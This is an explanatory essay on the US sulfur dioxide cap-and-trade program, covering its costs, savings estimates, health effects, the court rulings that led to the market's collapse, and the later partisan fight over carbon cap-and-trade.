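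Over Phase I, plants cut emissions by about twice as much as the law required and banked the spare allowances. They then drew on the bank slowly. Between 1999 and 2000, the emission rate covered by each year's new allowances fell by 53 percent for plants already in the program, but their actual rate fell by only 10 percent.

Emissions stayed above the cap for the first years of Phase II because plants used allowances they had banked earlier. The New York Public Interest Research Group, an environmental organization, criticized the program by comparing particular plants' emissions in 1999 with their emissions in 1995. Ellerman calls this comparison misleading because the largest drop came in 1995 itself. By the end of 2001, plants had kept 33.7 million tons out of the air, 29 percent more than they would have had to without banking. Acid builds up in soils and lakes over many years, so the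 running total probably matters more than emissions in any single year.

Economists at first thought that utilities had banked too many allowances. Schmalensee, Joskow and colleagues (1998), in *An interim evaluation of sulfur dioxide emissions trading*, concluded that utilities had misjudged the market and invested too heavily in cutting emissions. Ellerman and Juan-Pablo Montero later judged the banking more favorably. The right size for the bank depends on the return that owners need for holding allowances instead of selling them. Because allowance prices did not move with the stock market, owners needed only the return on a safe investment, which was low enough to justify a large bank.

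Compliance was almost perfect. According to Ellerman, the only units that fell short were a few very small new gas units in 2000. He attributes this partly to the market. Under prescriptive rules, a company with unusually high costs can ask the regulator for a delay or an exemption, and no other company makes up the difference. Under cap-and-trade, the company can buy allowances, which leaves fewer for everyone else.

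A voluntary part of the program worked less well. Utilities could enter plants in Phase I early and receive allowances based mostly on data from 1989 and 1990. More than 200 generating units joined for at least a year. Many had since switched to cleaner coal to save money, so their owners received allowances for cuts they had already made. Cramton (2000), in *A Review of Markets for Clean Air*, puts the resulting extra emissions at 1 to 2 million tons. Ellerman thought the option did little damage but was not worth the trouble of running.

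### Prices and costs against the forecasts

The price of an allowance fell to $65 in early 1996, and its peaks in 1999 and 2001 were only slightly above $200. Most forecasters had expected $250 to $400 in the first years and $500 to $1,000 once utilities had used up their banked allowances. In 1997 Carol Browner, the head of the EPA, contrasted a price of less than $100 with an industry forecast of $1,500. The next year Janet Yellen, chair of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, also cited the low price as evidence of what trading had saved.

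Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues (2000), in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*, rejected this reasoning. A low price proves that the forecasts were too high, but something other than trading may have made the cuts cheaper. A low price also doesn't prove that the market was working well, since the utilities that trade set the price and many others may be ignoring it. In addition, most of the high forecasts were for Phase II, which had not started.

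The allowance price also understated what utilities had spent. A scrubber built for Phase I cost an average of $286 per ton removed, of which only $65 varied with use. Owners who had already paid for the equipment had good reason to keep running it even when allowances were cheap. This held down emissions and therefore demand for allowances.

Total costs are a better guide. Forecasts from 1989 and 1990 put the full program at $2.3 billion to $6 billion a year. Chan and colleagues report that by 1998 the utilities' research institute expected $1.7 billion and the think tank Resources for the Future expected $1.1 billion. For 1995, the first year, *Markets for Clean Air* put the cost at $726 million and Carlson and colleagues put it at $832 million. A few estimates of Phase I costs made shortly before it began were close. The actual cost per ton in 1995 was 3 to 15 percent above the estimates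 that assumed full use of trading and 20 to 35 percent below those that assumed little trading.

### How plants complied

Most plants complied by burning different coal. Schmalensee and Stavins give the following breakdown for the units required to take part in Phase I.

| Main method | Share of units | Share of emission cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Switching to low-sulfur coal or blending it with other coal | 52% | 59% |
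| Obtaining extra allowances as well as switching coal | 32% | 9% |
| Installing a scrubber | 10% | 28% |
| Closing the unit | 3% | 2% |
| Other | 3% | 2% |

Other estimates put scrubbers' share of the cuts higher, between 37 and 40 percent. Either way, a small number of scrubbers accounted for much of the reduction, because a scrubber removes most of a plant's sulfur, while switching coal may remove only part of it.

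Forecasters did not anticipate that Midwestern plants would blend local coal with low-sulfur coal from the Powder River Basin of Wyoming and Montana. The western coal contains more water and ash than the Midwestern coal that many boilers were built to burn, and a boiler running on it alone would lose some generating capacity. Forecasters had therefore expected the plants to install scrubbers or buy low-sulfur coal from Appalachia. Plant engineers instead added a little western coal to the local kind and raised the proportion until the boilers began to perform worse.

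Utilities at first relied little on buying allowances from other companies. Cramton reports that they met about 75 percent of their demand for extra allowances by moving them between their own units. Only one utility relied heavily on purchases. The outside market still mattered because it gave every company a price to compare with its own costs. But a rule that let each company average emissions across its plants could have achieved some of the same savings without a national market. Congress had written such a rule for nitrogen oxides into the same part of the 1990 law.

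### Cheaper coal by rail

Western coal became affordable in the Midwest largely because of a change in railroad law. Until 1976 the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal agency, set freight rates. Acts of Congress in 1976 and 1980 let railroads set their own rates and sign private contracts with customers. The average rate for carrying Powder River coal to Midwestern power plants fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993.

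By the early 2000s, Powder River coal delivered to the Midwest cost about 97 cents per million Btu, compared with $1.16 to $1.32 for high-sulfur coal from northern Appalachia and Illinois. In the Northeast, which is farther from the western mines, it still cost more than local high-sulfur coal.

Some plants switched to cleaner coal simply to save money. Emissions from the units in the program fell between 1985 and 1993, before any of them needed an allowance. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the reductions in the program's early years to railroad deregulation and two-thirds to the program. Ellerman cites an estimate that cheaper western coal had eliminated the need for about 1.7 million tons of Phase I cuts, roughly half of what early forecasts had assumed.

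The same change explains most of the error in the cost forecasts. Carlson and colleagues calculated that the cost of removing one more ton at a typical plant fell by about $250 between 1985 and 1995, $200 of it because of coal prices and $50 because of better technology. Cheap rail freight also reduced the benefits of trading. Plants gain from trading only when their costs differ, and their costs became more alike as western coal reached more of the country at a reasonable price.

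Deregulation would have lowered the cost of an ordinary emission limit too, though it would have done much less for a scrubber mandate.

### What trading saved

Estimates of the program's savings over prescriptive rules range from 15 to 90 percent. Chan and colleagues took this range from a research summary presented at a 2011 workshop, and they cite three studies among its sources. Those studies differ because they compared the program with different alternatives, and because some measured potential savings from trading and others measured actual savings.

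Carlson and colleagues used plant records from 1985 to 1994 to estimate the cost of cutting each additional ton of emissions at plants that switched fuel. They projected costs for 2010, when they expected emissions to match the cap. In 1995 dollars, the cheapest way of meeting the cap would cost $1.04 billion a year. Applying the same limit on emission rates to every plant would cost $1.82 billion, and requiring plants to install scrubbers would cost $2.6 billion. Trading could therefore save 43 percent over the rate limit and 60 percent over the scrubber rule.

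In these figures, the savings over forced scrubbing come from two sources, though people often credit both to the market. Replacing forced scrubbing with a rate limit, which lets each plant choose its own method, saves about $780 million a year. Letting plants trade as well saves another $784 million. About half of the savings therefore comes from letting plants choose their method, which Congress could have done without creating a market.

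The projected cost of the rate limit is also less than half the $3.8 billion a year that the White House had estimated for the second phase of Bush's plan, which included trading. Nobody could have known in 1990 that an ordinary limit would have been so cheap, because that depended on later changes in coal prices and technology.

The projection for 2010 assumed that utilities would make every worthwhile trade, but they did not do so in the first two years. Carlson and colleagues estimated that plants spent $832 million in 1995, whereas a uniform rate limit would have cost $802 million and perfect trading $552 million. In 1996 they spent $910 million, compared with $777 million under the rate limit. By these estimates, trading had not yet saved any money. Utilities were new to the market, and many had long-term coal contracts or state regulators who favored scrubbers.

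Ellerman objects that this study used outdated figures for the cost of running scrubbers, $274 million a year instead of $89 million. Correcting the error brings the estimate of actual spending close to his own. But he acknowledges that it does not restore the missing savings, because the same scrubbers would also have been cheaper to run under the rate limit.

*Markets for Clean Air*, which Ellerman wrote with Joskow, Schmalensee and others, is more favorable to trading. They added up costs plant by plant, using reported spending on equipment and the extra price utilities paid for low-sulfur coal. They compared the program with an alternative in which each unit could emit only as much as its own allowances covered, without trading or banking. Over 13 years, they expected the program to cost $16 billion and save $20 billion, or about 55 percent, relative to that alternative. Banking accounted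 for only $1.4 billion of the saving. Cramton, whose review is otherwise full of praise, calls the alternative "a bit of a straw man". It would stop a company from shifting emissions even between two boilers at the same plant, which few regulators would insist on. The estimates for the early years also assume that utilities made nearly efficient choices, so they cannot show how many good trades utilities missed.

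Keohane (2003), in *What Did the Market Buy?*, modeled each plant's decision whether to install a scrubber and compared trading with a uniform rate limit that achieved the same total cut. The limit would have led to about a third more scrubbers, many of them at plants where scrubbing was expensive. Trading saved $150 million to $270 million a year, or 16 to 25 percent.

Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, examined 761 older coal units in 2002, when Phase II was under way but the EPA had not yet proposed stricter rules. Owners could choose among 72 combinations of coal supply and scrubbing for each unit. From these choices, the researchers estimated that a typical owner valued avoiding a ton of emissions at about $164. Allowances cost $150 to $200 at the time, so owners seem to have responded to the market price. The program saved about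 $200 million that year compared with a uniform rate limit that allowed the same total emissions. The savings were roughly 20 percent of what the units spent on compliance.

That figure probably understates what trading would have saved in the long run. In 2002, the units in the study emitted 40 percent more than that year's allowances covered. The rate limit in the comparison was therefore fairly loose, and trading saves less when limits are loose. The estimate also leaves out the value of banking. On the other hand, some owners wasted money. Fourteen of the units had installed scrubbers after 1995 that removed sulfur dioxide at $247 to $1,702 a ton, which added an estimated $88 million to costs in 2002 compared with buying allowances.

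| Study | Years | Alternative to the program | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson and colleagues | 2010 (projected) | Scrubbers required | 60% |
| Carlson and colleagues | 2010 (projected) | Uniform rate limit | 43% |
| Carlson and colleagues | 1995 and 1996 | Uniform rate limit | None; costs 4% and 17% higher |
| Ellerman, Joskow and colleagues | 13 years (partly projected) | Each unit held to its own allowances | 55% |
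| Keohane | Years before 2003 | Uniform rate limit | 16–25% |
| Chan, Chupp and colleagues | 2002 | Uniform rate limit | About 20% of actual costs |

None of these results comes near 90 percent. Comparing actual spending with old forecasts for a scrubber mandate can produce a figure that high. Studies from 1983 put the annual cost of the Waxman–Sikorski bill at $7.9 billion to $11.5 billion in 1995 dollars, at least about ten times what utilities spent in 1995. But this comparison credits trading with savings that came from lower rail rates and with differences caused by forecasting errors, and the bill would have required much larger cuts than plants made that year.

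The estimates by Keohane and by Chan, Chupp and colleagues are the most useful for judging trading itself, because they compare what plants actually did with a rule that a legislature might plausibly have passed. They suggest that trading saved around a fifth of the cost, which is a worthwhile gain but much less than the program's reputation implies.

### Scrubbers and patents

Economists had also expected trading to encourage invention, because a plant can sell an allowance for every extra ton it removes, whereas it gains nothing by beating a fixed limit. Scrubbing did become cheaper, costing $286 a ton at the scrubbers built for Phase I and $204 at those built for Phase II, compared with a forecast of $464.

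New technology explains only part of this. Plants with scrubbers ran for about 85 percent of the hours in a year instead of the expected 65 percent, which spread the cost of the equipment over more tons. The program contributed to this heavier use because plants with scrubbers could burn cheap high-sulfur coal without needing many allowances. Better instruments also cut operating costs, but Ellerman thinks this probably reflected advances in information technology throughout the economy.

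The evidence from patents is mixed. David Popp found that inventors took out slightly fewer scrubber patents after 1990, but that the new ones improved the share of sulfur that scrubbers removed, which had not risen before. This fits the incentives, because under the 1977 scrubber rule a plant had no reason to pay for equipment that removed more than the required 90 percent. Another group of researchers found the same decline in patents, but found that removal rates had been improving all along, which they credited to experience with running scrubbers.

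A mandate also encourages invention, since it guarantees manufacturers a market. Trading did more to encourage methods that a mandate would have ruled out. Carlson and colleagues note that blending coal would often not have been enough to meet a uniform limit, so plants would have had less reason to develop it without the option of buying allowances. Schmalensee and Stavins later judged that the program gave much stronger incentives for innovation than traditional rules generally do. The patent record supports the weaker conclusion that trading changed the kind of invention more than the amount.

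### Health, lakes and forests

The program was meant to reduce acid rain, but its greatest benefit was better human health. Some sulfur dioxide turns into sulfate particles less than 2.5 micrometers across, small enough to travel deep into the lungs. During the 1990s, researchers found growing evidence that such particles shorten lives. Schmalensee and Stavins report estimates of $59 billion to $116 billion a year in benefits and $0.5 billion to $2 billion in costs. Better health accounts for more than 95 percent of the estimated benefits. Some studies at the time the law passed had predicted that benefits would roughly equal costs.

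Schmalensee and Stavins conclude that the government did "the right thing for the wrong reason", and they describe the health benefits as completely unanticipated. Ellerman, however, recalls that research had begun to implicate fine particles by 1990, and that this was one of several motives for cutting sulfur dioxide. People therefore suspected the danger without knowing how large it was.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the value economists place on preventing a death. Chan, Chupp and colleagues used $6 million and estimated that the sulfur dioxide still coming from plants in the program in 2002 did $120 billion of damage a year, including about 21,000 early deaths. At $2 million, the estimate falls to $46 billion. The program's benefits would shrink by a similar proportion and still far exceed its costs. However, any rule that removed the same tons from the same places would have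 produced the same benefits.

The same estimate of remaining deaths suggests that Congress set the cap much too high. When Congress chose the target, it had no credible estimates of the benefits of different caps. Officials picked a cut large enough to satisfy environmentalists and keep Bush's campaign promise, but small enough to avoid the steep rise in costs they expected from deeper cuts.

The lakes and forests that the law was meant to protect are taking much longer to recover than people assumed in 1990. Less acid fell on them once emissions dropped, and sulfate in the air declined by as much as half in parts of the Northeast and mid-Atlantic. By 2002 sulfate in lakes and streams had declined in every monitored region of the eastern United States except Virginia. In the Adirondacks and parts of Pennsylvania, the land had begun to regain its ability to neutralize acid, an early sign of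 recovery. Most estimates of the ecological benefits are lower than the program's costs, although one study in 2006 found that recovery in the Adirondacks alone could justify the expense.

### Where the pollution went

Ellerman reports that the Midwest made about 80 percent of the reductions in sulfur dioxide. Critics had feared that Midwestern plants would buy allowances instead of cutting emissions, leaving the Northeast with its acid rain, because an allowance was good for a ton emitted anywhere in the country. A scrubber costs much the same whether it removes a little sulfur or a lot, so the cost per ton is lowest at large, busy plants that burn high-sulfur coal, and most of those were in the Midwest. Cramton considers this partly luck, because the cheapest places to cut emissions happened to be the ones that caused the most harm.

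The absence of obvious hot spots does not mean that trading had no effect on where people breathed polluted air. Chan, Chupp and colleagues modeled the health damage in 2002 under two alternatives to the program:

- With a uniform rate limit on the 761 older coal units, damage would have been about $170 million higher than it was, a difference of only 0.18 percent. The limit would have lowered emissions at some plants and let others emit more, and both groups were near large populations.
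- With no trading, every plant in the program would have emitted only what its own allowances covered, including any it took out of its bank that year. Total emissions would have been the same as under trading, but damage would have been $2.1 billion lower, or about 1.8 percent, with nearly 400 fewer deaths.

Trading did more harm in the second comparison because it moved emissions from west to east. Plants west of the Mississippi, where fewer people live, tended to sell allowances to plants in the Midwest and East, which were farther from low-sulfur coal and had higher costs for cutting emissions. Trading raised the damage by 5 to 10 percent in most of Maryland, northern Virginia, and central and eastern Pennsylvania. It lowered the damage on the coast north of New York City, where plants emitted less than their allowances permitted.

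The researchers warn against calling the market a failure by comparing the $2.1 billion in damage with the $200 million in savings, because the damage figure covers every plant in the program and the savings figure covers only the 761 older coal units. The damage figure also depends on their assumptions. It falls to $750 million with a lower value for preventing a death, and rises to $3.4 billion with a higher estimate of how deadly the particles are.

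The no-trading case may even overstate the program's benefits, because it assumes that clean plants would have used all their allowances if they could not sell them. Congress had given plants in states like California far more allowances than they needed, and state limits would have kept many of those plants from emitting that much. Without trading, the spare allowances would have gone unused. With trading, eastern plants could buy them and burn dirtier coal, so some of the spare allowances led to more pollution in crowded states.

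Economists have proposed exchange rates that vary by place, so that a plant upwind of a large city would need more allowances for each ton than a plant in an empty part of Wyoming. This approach is similar to, but simpler than, the separate licenses Montgomery suggested in 1972. It would have reduced the harm from trading but required Congress to decide how much worse a ton from Ohio was than a ton from Wyoming.

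## Why the sulfur dioxide market collapsed

Congress gave the EPA no power to lower the cap of 8.95 million tons a year. According to Schmalensee and Stavins, it was widely recognized by the late 1990s that the harm from fine particles justified deeper cuts, and that other parts of the Clean Air Act would eventually require them. To require deeper cuts, the EPA needed either a new law or authority from another part of the existing one, and President George W. Bush's administration tried both.

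### Clear Skies

In February 2002 Bush proposed Clear Skies, which would have lowered the cap to 4.5 million tons in 2010 and 3 million in 2018. It would also have created markets for nitrogen oxide and mercury emissions from power plants. James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican who sponsored the Senate bill, praised it for leaving behind "the confusing, command-and-control mandates of the past".

The Clear Skies bill failed in March 2005, when the Senate environment committee split 9 to 9. Nine Republicans voted for it. Seven Democrats voted against it, along with James Jeffords, a Vermont independent, and Lincoln Chafee, a Rhode Island Republican whose father had introduced the first President Bush's clean air bill in the Senate. Opponents argued that enforcing existing law would cut pollution further and sooner. Jeffords and Thomas Carper, a Delaware Democrat, had sponsored rival bills that,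 unlike Clear Skies, also limited carbon dioxide.

Those rival bills also relied on trading, at least for some pollutants, so the committee was divided mainly over how strict the caps should be, which gases they should cover and which older rules they should replace. Offering a market did not win over any of the committee's Democrats.

### An exchange rate instead of a new cap

The same month, the EPA completed the Clean Air Interstate Rule (CAIR). It relied on the "good neighbor" provision of the Clean Air Act, which requires each state to stop its pollution sources from contributing significantly to violations of national air standards in other states. CAIR covered 28 states and the District of Columbia. A state had to cut sulfur dioxide if it added at least 0.2 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter to the air in a place that violated the standard, then 15 micrograms.

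Under CAIR, the EPA left the number of Title IV allowances unchanged but reduced the emissions that each newer allowance covered. It set each state's sulfur dioxide budget at 50 percent of its Title IV allowances from 2010 and 35 percent from 2015. The trading program therefore required two allowances for each ton in the first phase and about 2.9 in the second (1 ÷ 0.35). Schmalensee and Stavins describe the requirement as two additional allowances per ton, or three in all, which is close to the second-phase rate but too high for the first.

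Allowances issued for years before 2010 would still cover a full ton. A plant that emitted 10,000 tons in 2012 could use 10,000 allowances saved from 2009 or 20,000 issued for 2012. This made old allowances much more valuable. In the EPA's *2006 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2006), the lowest winning bid was $860 for allowances usable immediately and $242 for those first usable in 2013.

### The price spike of 2005

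Allowance prices stayed mostly below $200 until the EPA proposed the Clean Air Interstate Rule (CAIR) in late 2003, then climbed to about $700 by the end of 2004. Sources differ on the later peak. Schmalensee and Stavins put it at more than $1,200 in 2005, while the EPA's *Allowance Markets Assessment* (2009) puts it in the $1,600 range in December 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's *National Electric Market Overview* (2008) gives the highest price of 2006 as $1,583, on January 3.

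The EPA and FERC both used data from the broker Cantor Fitzgerald, and their figures are consistent. The market price peaked at about $1,600 around New Year 2006, so "more than $1,200" is true but well below the peak. The auction price of $860 is lower because the EPA held the auction in March, after the market price had begun to fall.

The timing also helps separate the effect of CAIR from other causes. In the EPA's model, a pre-2010 allowance was worth $736 in 2010, close to the market price at the end of 2004. Several consulting firms later estimated the value at $800 to $1,000, although a few estimated as much as $2,000. Expectations about the rule can therefore explain a rise to between $700 and $1,000.

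Much of the remaining increase came from problems with fuel supplies. In May 2005, track failures on two railroads disrupted deliveries of Powder River coal. By December, low-sulfur coal in the Midwest cost three times as much as a year earlier, and some power companies switched to dirtier eastern coal, which required more allowances. Hurricanes Katrina and Rita reduced natural gas supplies in August and September, which made it more expensive to replace coal with gas. Installing a scrubber took at least two or three years, so many owners had no quick alternative to buying allowances.

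Most of these pressures eased in 2006. Gas prices fell, coal deliveries improved and plants installed more scrubbers. Sulfur dioxide emissions dropped 8 percent, and an allowance cost $465 by November 21. CAIR was still in force, so CAIR alone could not have justified a price of $1,600. The effects of policy and fuel on prices can be separated only roughly, because doubts about whether CAIR would survive in court also pushed prices down.

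Accounts differ on whether allowances were hard to buy. The EPA found no sign of a shortage and pointed to the 6.2 million allowances that owners had banked by the end of 2005. Schmalensee and Stavins cite research showing that tax and utility rules kept many allowances off the market. Both could be right, since owners do not necessarily offer banked allowances for sale.

### Why the court rejected CAIR

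North Carolina and several other parties challenged CAIR in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many cases against federal agencies. North Carolina objected that the EPA had no way to ensure that each upwind state would stop harming its neighbors, but it did not claim that trading itself was illegal. Utilities also challenged the rule, disputing among other things the EPA's authority to limit their Title IV allowances.

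On July 11, 2008, in *State of North Carolina v. EPA*, the court struck down the whole rule. The good neighbor provision applies to sources "within the State", but the EPA had required only the region as a whole to cut its emissions. The judges used the example of Alabama, whose power plants contributed to unhealthy air in Davidson County, North Carolina. Those plants could buy enough allowances to cover all their current emissions, so the region could meet its cap without any cut in the pollution reaching Davidson County from Alabama.

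The judges accepted that CAIR might have worked in practice. The EPA's modeling predicted that the sources affecting North Carolina would reduce their emissions even with trading. But the law required the EPA to ensure those reductions, and a prediction was not enough. The agency had allowed interstate trading of nitrogen oxides under the same provision since 1998, but nobody had challenged that part of the earlier program, so the court had never ruled on it.

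The D.C. Circuit also rejected the sulfur dioxide budgets, which the EPA had set as a fixed percentage of Title IV allowances. Those allowances were based on fuel use in the 1980s and aimed at acid rain, and the court found that the EPA had not explained why a percentage of them was the right limit for fine particles in 2015. The agency said it wanted to preserve the Title IV market, but that was not one of the provision's goals. The judges noted in a footnote that the EPA had "coincidentally" studied similar percentages for Clear Skies.

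Title IV set only a national total, whereas the good neighbor provision protected particular places, as Montgomery's separate licenses would have done.

On the day of the decision, the price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115. Buyers had been paying for its expected use under CAIR's stricter limits, and the decision removed that use. In December the court let CAIR stay in force until the EPA replaced it, because removing it at once would have sacrificed its environmental benefits, according to ELR's legal summary *North Carolina v. EPA* (2008). But prices kept falling because any lawful replacement would have to restrict interstate trading.

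### The 2011 rule and the price of a ton

The replacement, the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule, set a separate limit for each state and allowed only limited trading across state lines. It also created its own allowances, so utilities could not use Title IV allowances to comply. The EPA completed the rule in July 2011. The D.C. Circuit struck it down in 2012, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2014, and the rule took effect in 2015.

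The table shows the price of a Title IV allowance that its buyer could use immediately. It includes results from EPA auctions, beginning with *2005 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2005), and market prices from FERC and Schmalensee and Stavins. The 2011 figure comes from *Average prices for spot sulfur dioxide emissions allowances at EPA auction* (2011) by the EIA, the government's energy statistics agency. Auction prices are the lowest winning bids, except in 2004 and 2011, when they are averages.

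| Sale or date | Price |
|---|---|
| 2004 auction | $273 |
| 2005 auction | $690 |
| Market, January 3, 2006 | $1,583 |
| 2006 auction | $860 |
| 2007 auction | $433 |
| 2008 auction | $380 |
| Market, July 11, 2008 | $315 to $115 |
| 2009 auction | $62 |
| 2010 auction | $36 |
| 2011 auction | $2.81 |
| 2012 auction | $0.56 |
| 2018 auction | $0.06 |
| 2024 auction | $0.02 |
| 2025 auction | $0.01 |
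| 2026 auction | No bids |

Allowances had already lost most of their value by the 2010 auction, before the EPA proposed the 2011 rule. Power plants' emissions in 2010 were far below the old cap, so few owners needed to buy allowances. Schmalensee and Stavins call the shift to the 2011 rule the market's "death-knell". The rule removed the remaining hope that Title IV allowances would be useful under a stricter program. The EPA's Mercury and Air Toxics Standards, which do not allow trading, then forced coal plants to cut emissions further.

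People who had bought or saved allowances could lose heavily. Morgan Stanley paid $62 million for 70,000 of them at the 2006 auction. At the 2012 price, the same number would have cost about $39,000.

Sulfur dioxide emissions kept falling as the market failed. By 2023 they were 96 percent below their 1995 level, according to Earthjustice's *Acid Rain Program and "Islanded" Power Generation Facilities* (2026), an environmental law group's letter that cites EPA data. Other emissions markets survived. Xpansiv's *CSAPR Seasonal NOx Market Report* (2026) gives 2025 prices of $800 to $900 for one group of nitrogen oxide allowances under the Cross-State rule. These allowances still trade because they remain scarce.

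### The program in 2026

Title IV remains in force, but almost no market is left. Plant owners had until March 2, 2026 to obtain allowances for their 2025 emissions, according to the EPA's *Key Program Dates & Contacts*. The EPA's *2025 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2025) shows that a single bidder, listed only as "J. M.", bought the right to emit 250,000 tons for $2,500. The agency's *2026 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2026) shows no bids.

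The cap no longer limits emissions. Power plants emitted 96 percent less sulfur dioxide in 2023 than in 1995, or at most about 640,000 tons if their 1995 emissions were no higher than in 1990. Emissions could increase more than tenfold before reaching the cap. The reductions below the cap therefore depend on other regulations, cheap natural gas and the closure of coal plants.

Some of those regulations are becoming weaker. In February 2026 the EPA repealed stricter 2024 limits on toxic pollution from power plants. The repeal tripled the amount of particles that existing coal plants may emit directly, from 0.010 to 0.030 pounds per million Btu (Lucus, 2026, *EPA repeals stricter Mercury and Air Toxics Standards*). That limit does not cover particles that form later from sulfur dioxide. *Emissions Reductions at Coal Power Plants Continue to Offer Routes* reports that the administration has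 also delayed the closure of coal plants and plans to apply the national air standards more flexibly. The EPA had tightened one of those standards, for fine particles, to 9 micrograms per cubic meter in 2024.

The administration has also narrowed Title IV itself. In July 2026 the EPA (2026) announced that the program does not apply to power plants with no connection to the public grid, such as those built only to supply data centers. The agency reasoned that these plants neither sell electricity nor have to report to the Department of Energy. Earthjustice and the Natural Resources Defense Council replied that the EPA had taken the wrong definition from a 1990 government form, and asked it to withdraw the guidance. The EPA's example was a gas-fired plant, and natural gas contains very little sulfur, so the immediate effect on acid rain is probably small.

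### A fixed cap and new evidence

Congress had good reason to fix the cap in law. An owner who spends $200 million on a scrubber may be counting on years of spare allowances to sell, and saving allowances makes sense only if each one will still cover a ton of emissions later. If the EPA could have changed the cap at will, owners would have had less reason to invest early, and legislators would have had less confidence in the bargain they had just made over allowances.

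But the cap Congress had fixed was only one of the limits on sulfur dioxide. The same act required states to meet health standards that the EPA could tighten as evidence improved. Evans and Woodward (2013), in *What Can We Learn from the End of the Grand Policy Experiment*, blame the program's end on such conflicts within the Clean Air Act and on the several kinds of harm that sulfur dioxide causes, some of them local. The EPA could not adjust the cap, so it imposed stricter limits through other rules, and the price of allowances was unstable even though the cap stayed the same.

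Congress could have allowed for new evidence without giving the EPA unlimited discretion. For example, the law could have lowered the cap on a schedule if allowance prices stayed below a stated level. Schmalensee and Stavins note that regulators could see from the price what it cost to remove one more ton, but that the program gave them no way to respond. Alternatively, Congress could have let the EPA revise the cap every ten years, within set limits and with several years' notice. Owners would still have faced some risk, but they could have planned for it.

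An adjustable cap also has a political risk, because an agency that can lower the cap may be able to raise it under a different president. Congress could prevent this by allowing only reductions, but industry would then have more reason to oppose the law.

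## How cap-and-trade became a partisan issue

In the summer of 2008, while a court ruling was wrecking the sulfur dioxide market, both parties' presidential candidates, Barack Obama and John McCain, supported a national cap-and-trade system for carbon dioxide, which would have been a much larger market. Hillary Clinton, Obama's main rival for the Democratic nomination, supported one too. Schmalensee and Stavins list the expectation of a carbon cap among the reasons sulfur allowances lost value after their peak, because a carbon cap would also have reduced sulfur dioxide emissions.

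Most Senate Republicans did not share McCain's support for carbon trading. He and Joseph Lieberman, then a Democrat, had sponsored a carbon trading bill that the Senate rejected in 2003 by 55 votes to 43, with only six of the 51 Republicans in favor. Republican opposition in Congress thus predated the recession, Obama's budget plans and the conservative Tea Party movement, though these may have hardened it.

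Schmalensee and Stavins find it ironic that conservatives attacked an approach that Republican administrations had championed. George H. W. Bush's administration had even promoted emissions trading for carbon dioxide abroad, which the European Union first resisted and later adopted. But this is less ironic than it looks, because Republican presidents had used trading to lower the cost of controlling lead and sulfur after deciding to control them, while most Republican senators had never agreed to control carbon dioxide.

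### The Waxman–Markey bill

Henry Waxman, whose acid rain bill had failed in 1984, introduced a climate bill in 2009 with Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have capped carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases across most of the economy, cutting emissions from the sources it covered to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83 percent below it by 2050. As in 1990, the sponsors used free permits to win support. About 85 percent of all permits would have been free in the early years.

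The House passed the Waxman-Markey cap-and-trade bill on June 26, 2009, by 219 votes to 212. According to Schmalensee and Stavins, 83 percent of Democrats but only 4 percent of Republicans voted for it, whereas 87 percent of House Republicans had voted for the clean air bill in 1990. Forty-four Democrats voted no, so the bill would have failed without the eight Republicans who supported it.

Conservative Republicans and some Democrats from coal states called the bill "cap-and-tax". The label had some basis in economics, because a permit price raises the cost of burning coal or gasoline much as a tax would, and families may not care which of the two raised their electricity bills. It was also easier to defend because Obama's first budget, in early 2009, had included revenue from auctioning every permit. But the label left out that the bill returned most of the permits' value to utilities,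 industries and households.

In the Senate, supporters needed 60 votes to end a filibuster. Democrats held 60 seats for a few months, but several of their senators came from states that mined coal or depended on it. In July 2010 the Democratic leaders gave up without bringing a cap-and-trade bill to a vote.

### Polarization and its limits

Schmalensee and Stavins argue that cap-and-trade became partisan mainly because the parties grew further apart on nearly every issue. From the 1970s through much of the 1990s, votes on environmental bills usually split along regional lines, with members of both parties on each side, but by 2009 they split along party lines.

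They discuss four possible causes:

- Few people vote in primaries, the elections in which parties choose their candidates, and those who do tend to have the strongest views.
- States have redrawn more House districts so that one party is sure to win.
- People with similar politics increasingly live near each other.
- Campaigns have become so expensive that sitting members, who raise more than ten times as much as their challengers on average, are hard to beat except in a primary.

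Redistricting cannot explain polarization in the Senate, since state borders do not change, but primaries can affect both chambers. Most of the change came from new members replacing old ones, though some sitting members also shifted their positions. McCain was a moderate when he ran for president in 2008 but a solid conservative by 2010, when a Tea Party candidate challenged him for his Senate seat.

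If general polarization fully explained Republican opposition to cap-and-trade, Republicans would have opposed a prescriptive climate law just as firmly. The history of the Green New Deal, a broad set of climate proposals that Democrats promoted from 2018, fits this prediction. Rode and Ditto (2021), in *Can the partisan divide in climate change attitudes be bridged?*, describe research in which both liberals and conservatives supported the plan at first. Conservatives then turned against it, especially those who followed conservative media, although it was not a proposal for a carbon market.

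Polarization is a weaker explanation for why cap-and-trade in particular became an insult. Schmalensee and Stavins argue that opponents could have debated the risks of climate change or the cost of the bill but chose to attack cap-and-trade itself, which became "collateral damage". They warn that conservatives may regret this if a future Congress decides to act and adopts more expensive rules.

### Cost, auctions and the recession

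A carbon cap would have affected far more of the economy than a program that had started with 110 power plants. If these higher stakes explain the vote, opposition should have been strongest in places that relied on coal and heavy industry, whichever party represented them. Democrats fit this pattern, since many of their 44 no votes came from such districts. So do the eight Republicans who voted yes, three from New Jersey and one each from California, Delaware, Illinois, New York and Washington. But region no longer mattered for most Republicans. Only one of California's 19 House Republicans supported the bill, even though the state burned very little coal.

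The carbon program's expected cost was also less unusual than its scale suggests. The Congressional Budget Office estimated a net cost of $22 billion in 2020, or about $175 per household. Most Republican senators had voted for the 1990 clean air bill, which was expected to cost $20 billion a year in dollars that were worth more. The net figure leaves out large transfers from people who pay more for energy to people who receive permits, and the carbon cap would have become much tighter after 2020. Even so, if cost had been the only issue, a program that cost no more at first than the 1990 bill should have won more than eight Republican votes.

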